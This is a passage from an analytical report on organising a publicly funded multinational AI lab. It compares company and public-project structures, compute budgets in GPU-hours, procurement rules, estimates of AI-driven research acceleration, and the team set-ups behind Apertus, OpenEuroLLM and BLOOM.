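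Meta's models had recovered enough by August 2026 to rank ahead of Google's. The new structure may have helped, but Meta also changed its leaders, hired many researchers from rivals and spent far more at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much. The earlier years are more instructive. FAIR's independence gave a small team room to make LLaMA, but Meta then handed the work to a different group instead of building on that team. A public lab with exploratory teams can make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

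### DeepSeek: few ranks and open access to processors

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he also runs. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that staff had no fixed division of labour and that anyone with an idea could use the training processors without approval. One young researcher thought of a more efficient way for a model to process earlier text. DeepSeek formed a team to develop the idea, which took several months, and the technique became central to the company's models.

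Liang added that managers did assign resources from above once an idea showed promise. DeepSeek therefore let researchers explore loosely, then quickly moved promising ideas into a main effort where it concentrated its resources. The final training run for its V3 model of December 2024 used 2,048 GPUs for a total of about 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek put the cost of that run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

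The account of how DeepSeek worked is less reliable because it comes from Liang, the company's founder. He has given few interviews since, so it is hard to tell how much of the arrangement survived as the company grew into one of the dominant developers of open models.

### Features that a public lab can copy

These histories differ in many ways, but a few features recur. The table sorts them by whether a public lab can have them too.

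| Feature | Can a public lab copy it? | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides technical disputes on the main path | Yes | Funders or partner institutes reopen decisions |
| Shared code for training and testing | Yes | Two teams cannot rerun each other's experiments |
| Few large training runs | Yes | Each partner country expects its own model |
| Quick access to processors for small experiments | Yes, if the lab controls a block of them | Researchers wait weeks to test an idea |
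| Hiring in weeks | With legal exemptions | Candidates accept other offers before the panel meets |
| Buying equipment and services in weeks | With legal exemptions | Processors arrive a generation late |
| Product revenue | No | The budget assumes sales that nobody has tested |
| Data from very large numbers of users | Only on a small scale | Researchers guess what users need |
| Unreleased models that help with research | No, until the lab has its own | The gap with the leaders grows although the lab meets its plan |

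A single technical decision-maker costs nothing extra and prevents the duplication that Google had before 2023. This is politically difficult for a public lab. If seven countries pay, each may want its own institute to lead something, and a board of national representatives may try to settle technical disputes by compromise, though combining halves of two model designs seldom produces a good model. The founders can agree beforehand that the board sets the goal and can dismiss the technical head, but doesn't choose the architecture. They also need some protection in case the technical head is wrong. Google's experience with coding suggests giving a few people outside the main line of research the job of reporting what that research has neglected.

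Shared code is easiest to arrange at the start, before each team has written its own tools. French-Owen described OpenAI as keeping most of its code in one very large repository, with some duplication and uneven quality. A lab spread over several countries should agree on a shared repository before its first hires write any code. Partner universities will have their own software, and the lab should not let each keep it just to be polite.

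Interconnects also recommends making few models on a set schedule, keeping the core team small as the company grows, and doing long-term research outside the language-model teams. None of this needs an exemption or a large income. Letting staff use processors freely, as DeepSeek does, takes more preparation because many public supercomputers allocate time through applications. The lab can come close by negotiating one block of computing time for a year and letting its staff divide it up.

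### Features that need legal exemptions

A company can interview a researcher and make an offer within a week, while a public employer may first have to advertise the post, convene a panel, fit the offer into a grade and comply with other pay rules. The delay does the most damage at the beginning, when the lab is trying to hire several people who will come only if the others do.

Buying equipment has a similar problem. EU procurement rules generally apply to bodies that the state mostly finances or controls and that serve a general, non-commercial need. For large contracts under the standard open procedure, bidders normally get at least 30 days to bid, and the buyer must then wait 10 days between announcing the winner and signing, so the legal minimum is about six weeks. Writing the specification and comparing bids usually takes much longer, and a losing bidder can challenge the award. This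 is too slow for a lab that needs more storage in the middle of a training run.

Procurement rules already exempt many research service contracts, mainly those whose results don't belong exclusively to the buyer, but not ordinary purchases of processors. For those purchases, the lab can hold one competition in advance for a framework agreement and place orders under it as needs arise. Legislators can also exempt the lab from the usual procurement rules, as Britain did for ARIA, its agency for high-risk research.

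Such exemptions remove checks against favouritism and waste. The government could reasonably let the lab buy quickly but require it to publish each large contract afterwards, with the reason for choosing the supplier. Founders should secure the exemptions before announcing an opening date, since a lab that opens without them will spend its first year writing procedures.

### Revenue and user data

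Product revenue lets a company pay for a larger model with the income from the last one. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the main frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The industry still spends more than it earns, as DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, admitted in August 2026. The Next Web reported that he also called AI that improves itself a key part of the case for investing. Investors are paying the difference because they expect later profits, which a public lab can't promise.

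A public lab with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind every year. Suppose it starts with a tenth of a leader's training power and the leader triples its own each year. After two years the lab has a ninetieth of the leader's. With b at 0.3, the error formula used earlier gives the lab twice the leader's removable error at the start and almost four times as much after two years.

Older corporate laboratories had steadier funding. *The Next Bell Labs* (distressedscientists) notes that Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and BP's research venture lived on a parent company's income, while most AI firms still depend on outside capital. A public lab's nearest equivalent is a budget that legislators fix for several years. Unlike a lab funded by commercial revenue, it also has no business, such as search, to defend at the expense of its research.

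User data is harder to replace. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026. At that scale a company can see which requests fail, which answers people reject and which tasks they abandon, and turn the failures into post-training exercises. But Google still fell behind on coding, which suggests that the kind of task matters more than the number of users. A public lab could record the sessions of a few hundred engineers, clinicians or civil servants who agree to it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities collected about a million conversations by offering free chatbot access to people who consented to share them. That is a small fraction of what the companies see, but enough to find common failures.

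### Unreleased models that speed up research

Leading companies also use their own models for part of their research, and the best of these models are not yet available to others. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The assessment drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews.

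METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

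Human researchers remain in charge and use the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. These models affect both the research and estimates of how much AI speeds it up. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it could include the unreleased models.

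Other signs of acceleration are much weaker. In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed is not the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain. A July note by METR (2026) worked out what the figure could mean for a researcher's whole output. One standard economic model is

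Y = C^β · R^(1−β)

where Y is the researcher's output, C is code, R is all other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half, C rises eightfold and R stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A faster researcher must also still wait for experiments to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up by less.

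METR's main estimate is also limited, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A public lab therefore can't get either the models or the methods for using them.

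Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion about itself in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up of its AI research, although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the share of code changes that staff handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and that people still had to correct about 88%. It also reports that an internal index of 92 tests had risen about 30% faster since April than before (0.118 points a month against 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. Part of the assessment rested on a survey of only 12 senior staff. In the same week Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder,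 said that Gemini was already helping to build its successor, which can be true even if the lab as a whole is not moving much faster.

The two companies may really differ, since Google's own engineers say it came late to coding models. The measures differ as well, and Google's 30% matches the bottom of METR's range. A public lab should plan for both possibilities. Its distance behind a leader after t months is roughly

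G(t) = G₀ + (s_L − s_P)·t

where G₀ is the starting gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, and s_L and s_P are the speeds of the leader and the public lab relative to that pace. Take a lab that starts six months behind and keeps to the old pace. After a year it would be 18 months behind a leader moving at twice that pace, and just under 10 months behind one moving at 1.3 times. If released AI tools let the lab itself move at 1.5 times the old pace, it would be 12 months behind the faster leader.

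The lab should budget for the best AI tools it can buy and give them to every researcher. It also needs to check the contracts, because leading suppliers have forbidden customers to use their models' output to train competing models.

### Labs that failed with the same structure

Most published advice on organising an AI lab describes labs that succeeded at least once. Interconnects, for example, drew partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier companies. Failed labs rarely describe publicly how they worked, and their staff move on to new employers.

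Studying only successful labs can make an ordinary feature look like a cause of success. Suppose eight of ten successful labs had a single technical decision-maker. If 40 of 50 failed labs also had one, the proportion is 80% in both groups, and having one doesn't predict success. Nobody has counted the failed labs, which include Inflection AI, an American start-up that raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and concentrated a small, experienced team on its own large models. Its models did well on benchmarks but attracted too few users, and Microsoft hired most of the staff in March 2024.

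Comparing a lab with itself over time is a little safer, since many conditions stay the same. Google DeepMind led the field and then fell behind within a year under nearly the same structure, so its choice of priorities probably mattered more. A public lab's founders can collect some of the missing evidence cheaply by asking people who worked at Inflection, on the delayed Llama 4 model or on the abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro when the staff first knew something was wrong, and who had the power to change it.

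## Working out what the budget and computing power can pay for

A lab can pursue a main path only if it can put enough processors to work on one training run at the same time and still have computing power left for the experiments that come before it. Founders can check this with simple arithmetic before they hire anyone. For example, Libnanews reports that the seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative are studying an offer of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, on public machines that they have not yet named.

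### From hours to processors

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 processors busy day and night. The German supercomputer JUPITER has 24,000, a little over twice as many. No machine runs without interruption, and *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, assumes 80% utilisation. At that rate, the host centres would need to set aside about 14,300 processors to deliver the promised hours.

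The number of chip hours means little without the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts different processors into "H100 equivalents" by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, 1,979 trillion. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses the older A100, which manages about 624 trillion, so 100 million A100 hours would equal about 32 million H100 hours.

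A new machine is not always better for AI. LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer due in Finland in the second half of 2027, will use AMD's MI430X chip. This chip does almost nine times as much high-precision arithmetic as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but less than a fifth as much of the 4-bit arithmetic used for running AI models, according to *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026). High precision matters for scientific simulation, which Europe's public supercomputers must also support. Training usually needs 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so neither figure shows how well the chip would train a model, but the gap is wide enough to matter. The founders should ask for the offer to be stated in H100-equivalent hours and for the agreement to name the machines.

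### What the hours are worth

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that renting an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. DeepSeek's own figures for its V3 model work out at $2. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the GPU-hours in the European offer are worth $150 million to $300 million a year, or $750 million to $1.5 billion over five years.

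*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projected the cost of each year's most expensive training run. The last column compares that cost with the value of a full year of the European hours.

| Year | Projected cost of the leading run | Share that a year's hours would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | 14–27% |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | 5–11% |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | 2–5% |

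These projections may be too high. They grow at about 2.4 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found across 45 earlier frontier models. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the real figure could be higher. But Epoch's estimates count only hardware wear and energy, while a rental price also includes the owner's profit. The table therefore probably makes the public lab look somewhat closer to the leaders than it would be.

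A leading company's total spending on research computing is a better comparison, because companies have been putting more of their money into work around the final run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run took less computing power than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. Half a year of the European hours would be worth $150 million at most, about a fortieth of that $5.93 billion.

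The European offer looks much better beside the spending of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Using the accounts both had to publish when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Denain and Wu showed that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and that Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both companies released capable models on sums within the range of the offer. MiniMax may have saved money through a shortcut that a public lab could hardly take, though. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

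### Dividing the hours between the main path and exploratory teams

If the lab gives 75% of its hours to the main path and splits the rest evenly among ten exploratory teams, each team would get 2.5 million hours, enough to keep about 285 processors busy all year. A team could run about 540 three-day experiments on 64 processors each, a generous allowance for testing ideas on small models.

The main path would have 75 million processor-hours. A competent lab would not use them all on one training run, because it would have none left for testing which settings work. Using them all in one 90-day run would also take about 34,700 processors at once, nearly 50% more than JUPITER has.

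Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to "derisking runs" that prepare for the final one, other experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

A lab can use such a share to work out how many processors its final run needs:

N = H·f / (24·d)

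where N is the number of processors needed at once, H is the lab's total GPU-hours for the year, f is the share that goes into the final run, and d is the length of the run in days. With H at 100 million, d at 90 and f between 9.6% and 22.6%, the lab needs between 4,400 and 10,500 processors. JUPITER could supply that many. The run would use 10 to 23 million GPU-hours, which is three to eight times what DeepSeek reported for V3.

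At rental prices, however, that final run would cost only $14 million to $68 million, which is at most about 6% of the blueprint's figure for 2026 and 2.4% of its figure for 2027. This offer can therefore pay for a main path if the goal is a solid mid-sized model, but not if the goal is to match the leaders using their own method.

The shares come from only three companies, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use processors less efficiently because jobs fail and machines wait between runs, so final runs account for a larger share of useful computation than of spending. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. In theory, a lab that follows others can skip many experiments and spend more on the final run. MiniMax fits this theory, but Z.ai doesn't.

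The founders can raise f to get a bigger run, but this is a gamble. At 50% the lab would need about 23,100 processors, almost all of JUPITER, for three months, and would have half its hours left for everything else. Cutting the exploratory teams would not help much, because the main path already has far more hours than the final run takes, and the harder problem is getting thousands of processors in one place. Even if the exploratory teams and the main path split the hours equally, the main path would have 50 million, enough for the final run and at least as many hours again for its experiments.

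### Why hours on several machines do not add up to one large run

The processors in a large training run must combine their results after every step before any of them can continue. Very fast links keep this exchange short inside one machine.

Exchanging data between machines in different countries can take longer than the calculation. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the processors at each site would have to send about 800 gigabytes after every step. A dedicated line carrying 400 gigabits a second would need 16 seconds to send that one way, and the calculation for a step often takes no longer than that. The lab would be paying for thousands of idle processors. Mixing types of chip would slow training further because the whole run can go only as fast as the slowest chips, and software tuned for Nvidia processors needs more work before it performs well on AMD's.

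This is why Juijn and colleagues wanted no more than five campuses, joined by high-bandwidth connections, and warned governments against giving every participating country a share of the machines. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023, but it used its own network and chips. Researchers have also found ways for sites to exchange results less often during training. A public lab could try these methods, but it should not rely on them for its only large training run.

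Computing hours scattered across several sites are still useful, because most small experiments, tests of finished models and the production of synthetic data need no communication between sites. An exploratory team that uses 285 processors could work on almost any of Europe's supercomputers.

The lab also needs its computing hours at the right time. Pretraining needs a large block of processors for a few months, while a supercomputing centre can most easily lend the same number all year. The usual application routes make this harder. A presentation by EUSPA (2026), the EU's space programme agency, sets out EuroHPC's access rules. The extreme-scale route, for the largest requests, has two deadlines a year and a six-month review, so a lab that misses a deadline could wait almost a year for its processors. The AI route for scientific projects takes only a month to review, but it awards a fixed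 allocation. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge avoided the long wait, but its winner receives hours on "one or more" machines (EuroHPC JU, 2026), which does not guarantee a single large block.

Libnanews notes that the European initiative's launch document does not say which sites will provide the computing hours or how much each country will contribute. It adds that the value of those hours depends on whether the lab can use enough processors together for its most demanding experiments. The founders should get a written commitment from one host for a specific block, such as 10,000 processors for 90 days, before they approve a main path. That block would take up more than 40% of JUPITER, and other scientists would have to wait.

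The planned AI gigafactories would have more capacity. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* reports a goal of four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000. The larger ones could hold even the 34,700-processor run. But ITPro reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, with construction starting later that year and operations within 18 months, so a lab that opens in 2027 can't count on them for its first model. The rules also allow a gigafactory to spread its processors over several locations, including across borders, so a lab should ask about the largest connected block as well as the total.

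### What €1 billion and €30 billion allow

The European initiative has announced more than €1 billion for its first phase. Private partners account for €800 million of this over five years, as funding, computing time and engineering help. At rental prices, the countries' GPU-hours would be worth roughly €650 million to €1.3 billion over the same period, far more than the €200 million or so left after the private share. Either the total leaves out some of the hours, perhaps because they are still under study, or officials have valued them well below the market price.

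The cash matters more to the lab's director than the total, because computing time can't pay salaries. According to Libnanews, the founders have not published how much the lab will receive in cash. If half of the private contribution came as money, that would give the lab €80 million a year. Juijn and colleagues assumed an average cost of €500,000 per employee. At that rate, €80 million would pay about 160 people and leave nothing for other expenses. The lab also couldn't easily buy its own supercomputer, since LUMI-AI alone costs €387.8 million, more than a third of €1 billion.

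The much larger 2024 plan estimated that a competitive European lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and itemised €31.5 billion of that.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Links between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
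| Other operations | €1 billion |

Each superchip contains two AI processors, so the lab would have had 400,000, about 35 times as many as the European offer would keep running. The plan aimed to make Europe competitive by 2026, and its estimate has held up quite well for that year. Excluding staff, the estimate comes to about $10 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic's annual rate of spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and found that it was growing fourfold a year. The €31.5 billion would have bought Europe a place near the front for a year or two, after which governments would have had to pay again.

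Juijn and colleagues argued that a large investment is the cautious choice, because inferior models may find almost no users and a government could rent out unused processors if the lab failed. The point about users is sound for a lab meant to supply a general model, but weaker for research on new methods, which can be valuable before anyone uses a product. The rental argument is weaker than it seems, since chips lose value quickly as faster ones arrive.

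| Budget | What it can pay for | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| More than €1 billion, partly in kind, with 100 million GPU-hours a year | Ten well-equipped exploratory teams, reliability testing, adapting open models, and perhaps one mid-sized model a year if a host reserves the processors | Matching the leading runs of 2027, building a data centre, or serving a chatbot to the public |
| €30–35 billion over three years | Several large runs and several research programmes at once, on the lab's own machines | Staying level with the leaders after the money runs out |

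South Korea's planned frontier project has a budget between the other two. The European initiative has about as many processors available as the Korean project but less money, so its preference for new methods suits its budget. Its founders should be concerned if the announced computing hours stay at 100 million while the named machines get older, or if the main path starts using hours set aside for exploratory work before each large run. They should also step in if the lab plans a final run that takes much more than a quarter of its annual hours, since that usually means it has skipped the experiments that would show whether the run will work.

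## Setting up the team for the main technical path

Once a host has promised a block of processors, the lab needs a team with a tested design ready on the day the processors become available. In each development cycle, one person decides the architecture and the data, researchers test changes on small models, the team stops accepting changes on a fixed date, engineers train the model, and evaluators test it. The next cycle then starts on schedule.

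Two published accounts describe this cycle in detail. Nathan Lambert's account in Interconnects draws on his own experience of post-training, but its advice on pretraining relies mostly on the private conversations mentioned earlier, which outsiders can't check. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) documents how a Swiss public project built the language model of that name, including the experiments that failed.

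### The steps in order

The lab should first name the person who decides the model's architecture and training data. Most of this job is turning down proposals, because every research group will want its own idea in the model. Lambert warns against another common mistake, in which leaders order a team to adopt a technique that the experiments don't support. Such orders sometimes succeed, because many techniques work, but staff learn from them that evidence is optional. A lab can guard against this by requiring a short note for each accepted change, open to all staff, with the result that justified it. Apertus has three joint leaders, so a small group can share the role if its members agree beforehand how to settle disputes.

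Researchers then test each proposed change on the smallest model that gives a reliable answer. The Apertus team started from a standard design with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. They trained a variant for each major change, then combined the successful changes in a model with 3 billion parameters. It needed 30–40% fewer tokens than the standard design to reach the same error. They also trained their design on the data used for OLMo 2, another open model, and matched its error with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion.

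The smaller saving at the larger size is a reason to test at several sizes before committing. The open collaboration that trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in 2022 also tested most design choices at a small size, 1.3 billion parameters. It then acknowledged that later research cast doubt on whether those results held at full size (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). Apertus had a milder version of this problem. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, usually brings a clear improvement near the end of a run, but it did little for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspected that the rate had been too low throughout, and its tight schedule had left no time to test more values at scale.

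The third step is to set a freeze date, after which no changes enter the training run. The Apertus team left out a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, because it had not tested the design enough. Martin Jaggi, one of the team's three leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that the next base model, planned for the end of 2026, will use that design. Researchers accept a freeze more easily when they know their idea will go into the next run if it works.

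A lab can set the freeze date by counting back from the first day of its reserved block and leaving a few weeks for a rehearsal on the full number of processors. Each week that a late start leaves 10,000 reserved processors idle wastes 1.68 million GPU-hours, more than BLOOM's entire training run used.

The freeze still needs a short list of permitted changes. The Apertus team had chosen settings that let it double the number of processors partway through both runs and extend training from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Engineers also improvised a change while training the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters, by switching to a less precise number format that made training 26% faster. About 300 billion tokens later the error jumped, but they lost only about 2% of the run's tokens because they could go back to an earlier copy of the model. A lab could therefore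 reasonably allow late changes that it can reverse.

During training, most of the work is keeping the machine running. Slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software made the first Apertus runs uneven. Staff at CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, fixed these problems with the suppliers, kept spare machines ready and postponed software updates on the processors in use. Engineers also had to decide how often to save the model. They used a standard formula:

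T = √(2·S·M)

where T is the time between saves, S is how long a save takes, and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes 30 seconds and something fails every six hours, the team should save about every 19 minutes. Lambert advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them.

Evaluators then test the model, partly on tasks that nobody used to make development decisions. The Apertus team kept a separate set of benchmarks for this, and the results broadly agreed with those from the benchmarks it had tracked during development. Lambert cautions against relying too heavily on any single evaluation, since a team that optimises for one score can block progress in other areas.

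Finally, the team repeats the cycle on a published schedule. Jaggi plans two Apertus releases a year, with an improvement to the existing model in summer and a new base model towards the end of the year. One large pretraining run a year is realistic for a public lab with the budget from the last section. A regular schedule also keeps the team together, which matters because teams are slow to restart. Lambert estimated that Tülu 3, a 2024 project to post-train open models, would have taken about a month less if the group had worked on the same thing all year.

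### Why the core team stays small

The choices in a pretraining run depend on each other. A new data mix can change the best learning rate, and a new architecture can change how the software divides the model among processors. The people making these choices have to keep up with each other's work every day. A group of 12 people has 66 pairs who may need to talk, and a group of 60 has 1,770. Interconnects therefore treats the group that makes the final architecture and data decisions as nearly impossible to enlarge, and recommends putting a small team in one room.

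Other groups can grow because their work has a clear boundary. Someone can collect Finnish legal texts or write a test of medical advice without knowing the model's structure, and the core team can judge the result with a small experiment. Lambert says that acquiring data, writing evaluations and integrating components are all easy to scale, and that data work is often the most useful although it is the least admired. Engineers who build tools for the next generation of models are a partial exception. They have to talk to the researchers who will train those models, so the lab shouldn't put them in a distant department.

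Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 12 people under pretraining for Apertus, 25 under data, 35 under post-training, 19 under evaluation and 16 under infrastructure, with some names in more than one group. All but one of the infrastructure staff worked at CSCS, the supercomputing centre that hosted the training. A public lab that rents computing time should therefore ask its host to assign named engineers to the training run, since they will do much of the work needed to keep it going.

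Even BLOOM, which had very open membership, had a fairly small design group. More than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed, but the paper credits about 20 for architecture and more than 100 for data. This is weak evidence that small groups design better models, since author lists record who took part, not who made the decisions. It does show that a project can admit many people without involving all of them in the design.

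### Planning pretraining and post-training separately

A pretraining run happens once or twice a year, so a researcher whose improvement isn't ready when the run's design is frozen must wait months for the next one. Post-training runs are short and use little enough compute that a team can add improvements almost continuously. The lab should plan each pretraining run around one deadline, with a rehearsal beforehand, and release post-training improvements in small, frequent updates. Using the same schedule for both would either rush the pretraining decisions or leave the post-training staff idle.

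Tülu 3 gives an idea of the scale of post-training. More than 20 people worked on Meta's open Llama 3.1 models from mid-July to 21 November 2024, using between 100 and 600 processors at a time.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of experiments | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | About 80% | 8 or 32 processors, less than a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 processors, two to three days |
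| 405 billion | A handful of runs | 256 processors, several days |

The team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions, including some intermediate ones and competitors' models. Scores rose quickly and then levelled off, with a burst of new models in the last few weeks. Lambert said the main bottleneck was computing power, followed by a shortage of people willing to keep trying new data. Lambert also estimated that two to four engineers could apply such a recipe, but that the original research took about ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work.

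The whole Tülu 3 project used somewhere between 0.3 million and 1.8 million GPU-hours, at most about 2.5% of the 75 million that the main path would have in the earlier example. A public lab can do work on this scale, but it should plan for more than Tülu 3 used, because developers now rely much more on scored practice, which takes far more processor time than training on written answers.

The lab can practise post-training on an open model before its own pretraining run ends. Lambert found that recipes carry over well from small to large versions of the same model, but less easily to a different base model, so the team should leave a few weeks to adapt its recipe to the lab's own model. Without a post-training plan, a decent pretrained model can look worse than it is. The first Apertus models were weak at mathematics and programming, and their developers pointed out that most competing models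 had gone through scored practice that theirs had not.

### Three publicly funded models

Apertus, BLOOM and the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM are useful comparisons because all three had public money or public machines and divided the work among several institutions. They differ greatly in how much computing they use. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

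| | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 leaders, a core team of 17 and 70 other contributors | Staff of the partner organisations | Over 1,200 registered, 35 major contributors |
| Partners | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, with help from other institutions | 20 universities, companies and computing centres | Hugging Face and French researchers, then people from 38 countries |
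| Main model | 70 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 176 billion parameters |
| Processors for that model | Up to 4,096, on one machine | 1,024, on one machine | 384, on one machine |
| Estimated arithmetic, 6·N·D | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Technical leadership | The three leaders | A coordinator and a co-leading company | 30 working groups with chairs |
| Status in late 2026 | Regular releases | Base model released | Ended, model still available |

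#### Apertus

The main Apertus run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the CSCS contribution to the wider programme at more than 10 million. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6%, against 87.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size. Apertus did much better in languages other than English. The base model scored highest of the models compared on a multilingual test of everyday reasoning, and the post-trained model led the fully open models, those with public training data and code, on cultural knowledge.

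CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus on 24 July, with image and audio input. Imanol Schlag, another of the leaders, said the project does not aim to compete with private frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. Schlag (2026) counted more than 2.7 million downloads by May, but downloads are a poor measure of use, and Jaggi conceded that the team can't completely track how people use the model.

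#### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM began in early 2025 under Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, with the Finnish company AMD Silo AI as co-leader. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts the project's budget at about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), and the European Commission lists €20.65 million of EU funding. Hajič says the project's outside board of model developers and legal experts is only advisory.

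The consortium has produced good shared material, including open datasets and small reference models that let researchers compare data mixes. Its main model has come more slowly. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* set 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models. The 9-billion-parameter Prelude was still in training that month, although the consortium had already published unfinished versions. By early December, Lupa.cz reported that the base model was finished and a post-trained version was due within weeks. Prelude can't be fairly compared with chatbots until that version arrives. OpenEuroLLM says Prelude's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Following an existing design is a sensible way to limit risk, but it means the project shows little about how 20 partners would agree on a new architecture.

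#### BLOOM

BigScience, the collaboration behind the BLOOM model, trained it on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, using time granted by public computing bodies. The final run took about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Working groups organised themselves around parts of the project. Under BigScience's rules, a committee for the public machines could, by a two-thirds vote, veto how the project used them.

BLOOM had more parameters than Apertus but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. It compared well with other open models on many tests, but in February 2023 Meta's researchers judged that no open model of the time could compete with the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, which was about a third of BLOOM's size. The organisers designed BigScience as a temporary workshop, which lasted a year and a half (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*).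 It did not train a successor to BLOOM.

### What the comparison says about large consortia

The cases suggest that having many partners helps most when a project can divide the work. BLOOM's organisers let any three or more participants fluent in a language add it to the model, provided they chose the sources and guided the processing. Volunteers and research groups identified 252 sources this way. Letting partners add something in return for doing the work is much safer than giving them a share in designing the architecture, because the project can remove a poor source in one language without redesigning the model.

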